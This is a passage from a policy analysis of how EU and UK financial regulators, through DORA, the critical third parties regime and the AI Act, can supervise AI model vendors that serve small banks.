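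Two days after the withdrawal, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared this kind of dependence to the systemic risks of 2008 (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). Carney once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, so the comparison deserves some weight. But in 2008 banks had large losses on similar assets, whereas in June 2026 customers lost a three-day-old product and could still use its predecessors. The comparison would fit better if many banks came to need the same model to screen payments and could not do the work by hand.

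Supervisors are paying more attention to this possibility. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Some of its sources expected regulators to look harder at dependence on outside technology companies. Better recovery plans would limit the damage at each bank, but to find out how many banks share a model, an authority has to collect the same information from all of them or from the vendors. Authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom can supervise vendors directly if they designate them as critical.

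## Direct supervision of technology vendors in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks in the European Union to tell their supervisors which technology companies they use. EU authorities use this information to choose vendors to supervise directly. The United Kingdom has a narrower system, in which the Treasury designates "critical third parties". As of early December 2026, neither system covered Anthropic or OpenAI, but DORA changes a small bank's contracts even with vendors that have not been designated.

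### What DORA requires in a contract

DORA applies to information and communication technology (ICT) services. Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* gives the legal definition as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" on an ongoing basis. The staff assistant in purchase (a) easily fits this definition. The European Banking Authority also issued third-party guidelines in September 2026, but they cover other kinds of supplier, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

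A bank's contract for any ICT service must be in writing. Among other things, it must cover:

- what the vendor will provide, and to what service levels;
- the countries where the vendor works and processes data, with notice before these change;
- how the vendor protects the bank's data, and how the bank gets it back if the vendor fails or the contract ends;
- the vendor's help after an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand;
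- the vendor's cooperation with the bank's supervisors;
- each side's rights to end the contract.

If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must also include precise performance targets, an exit plan with a transition period, and "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" (Advisera, *Article 30*).

DORA, as adopted by the European Parliament (2022), treats a function as critical or important if its disruption would materially impair the bank's finances or services, or if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial services law. The word "defective" could bring in a chatbot that keeps running but misquotes the overdraft fee, if the errors were serious enough to threaten the bank's compliance. The US agencies' September 2026 proposal covers only disruptions, so it would not cover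 that chatbot.

These contract rules bind the bank, and a vendor can refuse the terms. But a European bank is asking for terms that nearly every bank, insurer and investment firm in the EU must also obtain, whereas a US bank that wants to change a $21,600 contract is asking for an individual concession. A vendor can write one supplement for all the EU firms, which has much the same effect as if they had negotiated as a group.

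### The register, and the relief for small firms

Each bank must keep a register of all its ICT contracts, mark the ones that support critical or important functions, and give the register to its supervisor on request. HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* reports that the EU authorities used these registers to decide which vendors to designate. US supervisors have no equivalent, so they would find it harder to count the banks that share a model vendor.

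The register is better at tracking companies than models. The standard template, adopted in 2024, sorts services into types such as data analysis and software as a service, but has no type for AI models. It also covers subcontractors mainly where they support a critical or important function. If a bank decides that its core provider's chatbot does not support such a function, the chatbot's model vendor may not appear in the register.

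The relief for small firms does little to help small banks. *DORA Art 30*, from The Art of Service, explains that a microenterprise, which has fewer than 10 employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, can delegate its audit rights to an independent party appointed by the vendor. A bank with 60 employees is too big to qualify. A simplified set of rules on managing technology risk covers some small investment firms, payment companies and pension funds, but not ordinary banks. Member states may exclude a few kinds of institution, including Irish credit unions. Other firms have only the general principle that they should apply the rules in proportion to their size and risk.

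### Who is on the EU's list

Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly designate critical providers. They consider four things:

- how badly a large failure at the vendor would affect financial services, given the number and size of its customers;
- how important those customers are to the financial system;
- how far they rely on the vendor for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors;
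- how hard the vendor would be to replace.

In November 2025, the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. The list also includes FIS, the core banking provider that is developing an anti-money-laundering agent with Anthropic.

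No company is on the list because of its foundation models. A bank that buys Gemini from Google Cloud has a designated vendor, but one that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI does not. If a bank gets a Claude model through AWS, the EU authorities supervise AWS but not Anthropic, which trained the model. They may still learn something about Anthropic, since Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that they could look at fourth parties by reviewing how designated vendors manage subcontractors.

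Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA lets vendors apply for designation without waiting for the authorities to choose them. But the officials gave no timetable, and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported only that DORA "could eventually reach" such companies.

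### What the lead overseer can do

Each designated vendor has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect the vendor's premises and issue recommendations. The recommendations can cover security, subcontracting, the terms on which the vendor serves financial firms, and how it rolls out updates. An overseer could therefore recommend that a model vendor give banks a month to test each new version, a term that no small bank could obtain by itself.

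The vendor does not have to follow the overseer's recommendations. It has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation or explain why not, and the overseer can publicise a refusal or a poor explanation. The overseer can fine the vendor only if it withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report on what it has done about a recommendation. These fines run daily for up to six months, at no more than 1% of the vendor's average daily worldwide turnover. A vendor with €7.3 billion in annual turnover takes in €20 million a day, so it would pay up to €200,000 a day, or about €36 million in total, which is half a percent of its annual turnover.

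If a vendor ignores a serious risk, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat probably influences vendors more than the fines do, but carrying it out would also hurt the banks. They would lose the product much as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June, though probably with more warning.

### The UK's critical third parties

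The UK regime grew out of concern about cloud computing. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, as HM Treasury (2024) recounts. Parliament created the regime in 2023.

The Treasury decides which vendors to designate, usually on a recommendation from the regulators. The regulators are the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees firms' conduct. The Treasury can designate a vendor only if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* describes a designation process of about six months.

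A designated vendor must manage the risks to its critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, especially in a major incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The detailed rules also require it to control changes to those services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and send the regulators an annual self-assessment. The regulators can publicly censure a vendor that breaks the rules or restrict its business with financial firms.

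The first designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist model vendor, although earlier in the year a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies (FIN, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026).

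Designation also brings only part of a vendor's business under oversight. According to the Treasury's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight applies only to the "systemic services" that a vendor supplies to the financial sector. An assistant that drafts letters is unlikely to be a systemic service, so Google Cloud's designation may give a small UK bank no protection when it buys Google's assistant.

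### The documents that the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties directly on companies that supply general-purpose models, whether or not any financial regulator has designated them. Under Article 53, they must:

- keep technical documentation on the model and give it to regulators on request;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems;
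- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used to train the model.

The second duty is closest to what US supervisors suggested banks ask for. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limitations well enough for the other company to meet its own legal duties. It covers the tasks the model is intended for, the acceptable-use policy, the types of input and output, the technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The vendor must keep it up to date, but may protect trade secrets. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, under which vendors promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days in most cases.

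In purchase (a), a bank that only subscribes to a staff assistant has no right to this package, because the vendor has already built the finished product. The law gives the bank only the public training summary, unless it builds its own tool on the model. The software firm behind a loan-file summariser and a core provider that adds a model to its chatbot do have a right to the package. A European bank making purchase (b) or (c) can therefore ask its supplier for documents that the supplier is entitled to have, which makes the model vendor's refusal to disclose information a weaker excuse than it would be in the United States.

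These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Vendors have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law, but vendors may give British software firms the same documents, since they have already written them.

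### A small European bank buys a staff assistant

Suppose a bank in an EU country has €400 million in assets and 60 employees, and pays €30 a month per employee for a model vendor's assistant. Staff may not enter customer records and may use the assistant only for drafting and research, so it does not support a critical or important function. The contract therefore needs only the basic terms, not the stricter ones that apply to such functions.

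As of November 2026, Anthropic's standard terms included no service levels and no clause on examinations by regulators. A US bank can note these gaps in its file and sign, but a European bank would break the law by doing so. It needs either a supplement to the terms from the vendor or a different seller, such as a cloud company with a ready-made contract for financial firms.

| Subject | What EU law gives the bank | What the bank must still do |
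|---|---|---|
| Data | Compulsory terms on location, protection and return | Stop employees pasting in customer records |
| Service levels | A written description, which may promise very little | Decide whether the promise is good enough |
| Supervisors' access | A vendor that must agree to cooperate | Enter the contract in its register |
| The vendor's liability | No limit on how low the cap can be | Avoid uses that could cause a large loss |
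| Information about the model | A public summary of the training content | Read the system card and save a copy |
| Changes to the model | No right to test a new version first | Repeat its own test questions regularly |
| Accuracy | No minimum standard | Test the assistant and check its drafts |

The European bank gains most on the first three subjects, where the 2023 US guidance was already reasonably good. For the last two, it must do the same testing as a US bank. It also remains responsible for choosing the vendor and planning how to manage without it. In November 2026 the European Central Bank advised financial institutions to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks, according to *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*, from the Luxembourg outlet Paperjam. The bank can use the register to start the map, and its fallback for a drafting assistant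 is to have employees write the letters themselves.

### The cost to small firms

Compliance takes up a larger share of staff time at a small bank than at a large one. If the example bank has 80 ICT contracts and spends two hours amending and recording each, the work takes 160 hours, or 160 minutes for each of its 60 employees. At the same rate, a bank with 6,000 employees and 800 contracts would spend 16 minutes per employee. A small software firm may also decide that audit rights and exit plans are too much trouble and stop selling to banks, which would leave the banks more dependent on large vendors.

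Standard contract supplements reduce the first cost, and most of the work on the register comes in the first year, but neither fact helps much with the second problem. EU officials have acknowledged that the rules could work better. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, told financial firms and consumer groups at a meeting in October 2026 that DORA must "work well in practice", according to The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026).

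Vendors pay for their own supervision under DORA, and UK regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of supervising vendors, as Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports. Vendors will presumably pass some of these costs on to banks through higher prices, but a shared inspection costs far less than a separate review by every bank.

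### Outages and security instead of answers

The EU and UK systems are designed mainly to keep services running and data safe. The FCA says its oversight is limited to the resilience of the services vendors provide. An overseer could find that a model vendor has excellent backups and access controls without learning whether its model leaves liens out of loan summaries.

Defenders can point out that outages and breaches are common and that supervisors know how to examine for them. Third parties caused a third of the failures in the EU authorities' first annual report on technology incidents, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). An overseer also could not easily set one accuracy standard for a general-purpose model. A product with one task, such as the summariser, is easier to judge, and DORA requires performance targets if the product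 supports a critical or important function. A bank that relied on the summariser for most of its lending could argue for a target on missed liens, and the software firm could not easily object that such targets were unusual.

No such requirement applies to the staff assistant. That seems acceptable as long as an employee reads every draft, because the employee knows more than the vendor about what the letter should contain.

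### Slow designation and limited reach

The UK made its first designation five years after the Financial Policy Committee's warning. The EU was faster, publishing its list ten months after DORA began to apply, but a year later the list still included no specialist model vendor. Part of the reason is that the criteria give weight to critical or important functions. If thousands of banks each correctly class their AI assistant as unimportant, the registers will show a widely used vendor that no bank critically depends on. That could be accurate today but out of date within a year if banks start using the same vendor's agents to process payments.

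Waiting has some justification, because designation takes substantial resources and a supervisor that designates every promising vendor will examine none of them well. Designation also applies to a company rather than a single model, so the authorities don't have to repeat it when the vendor releases a new one. Even so, the companies' reported interest in joining suggests the EU authorities could begin with a volunteer.

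Supervising vendors based abroad is a harder problem, since the main model vendors are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers, even after designating their European subsidiaries. Under DORA, financial firms can keep using a designated vendor from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months, which gives the overseer an office to inspect. British and EU authorities agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech*, 2026).

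Direct supervision would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because a lead overseer could not have overruled the US government. The US order targeted foreign nationals, who make up nearly all of a European bank's staff. The overseer could, however, have asked Anthropic beforehand how it would handle a sudden withdrawal and recommended a tested substitute.
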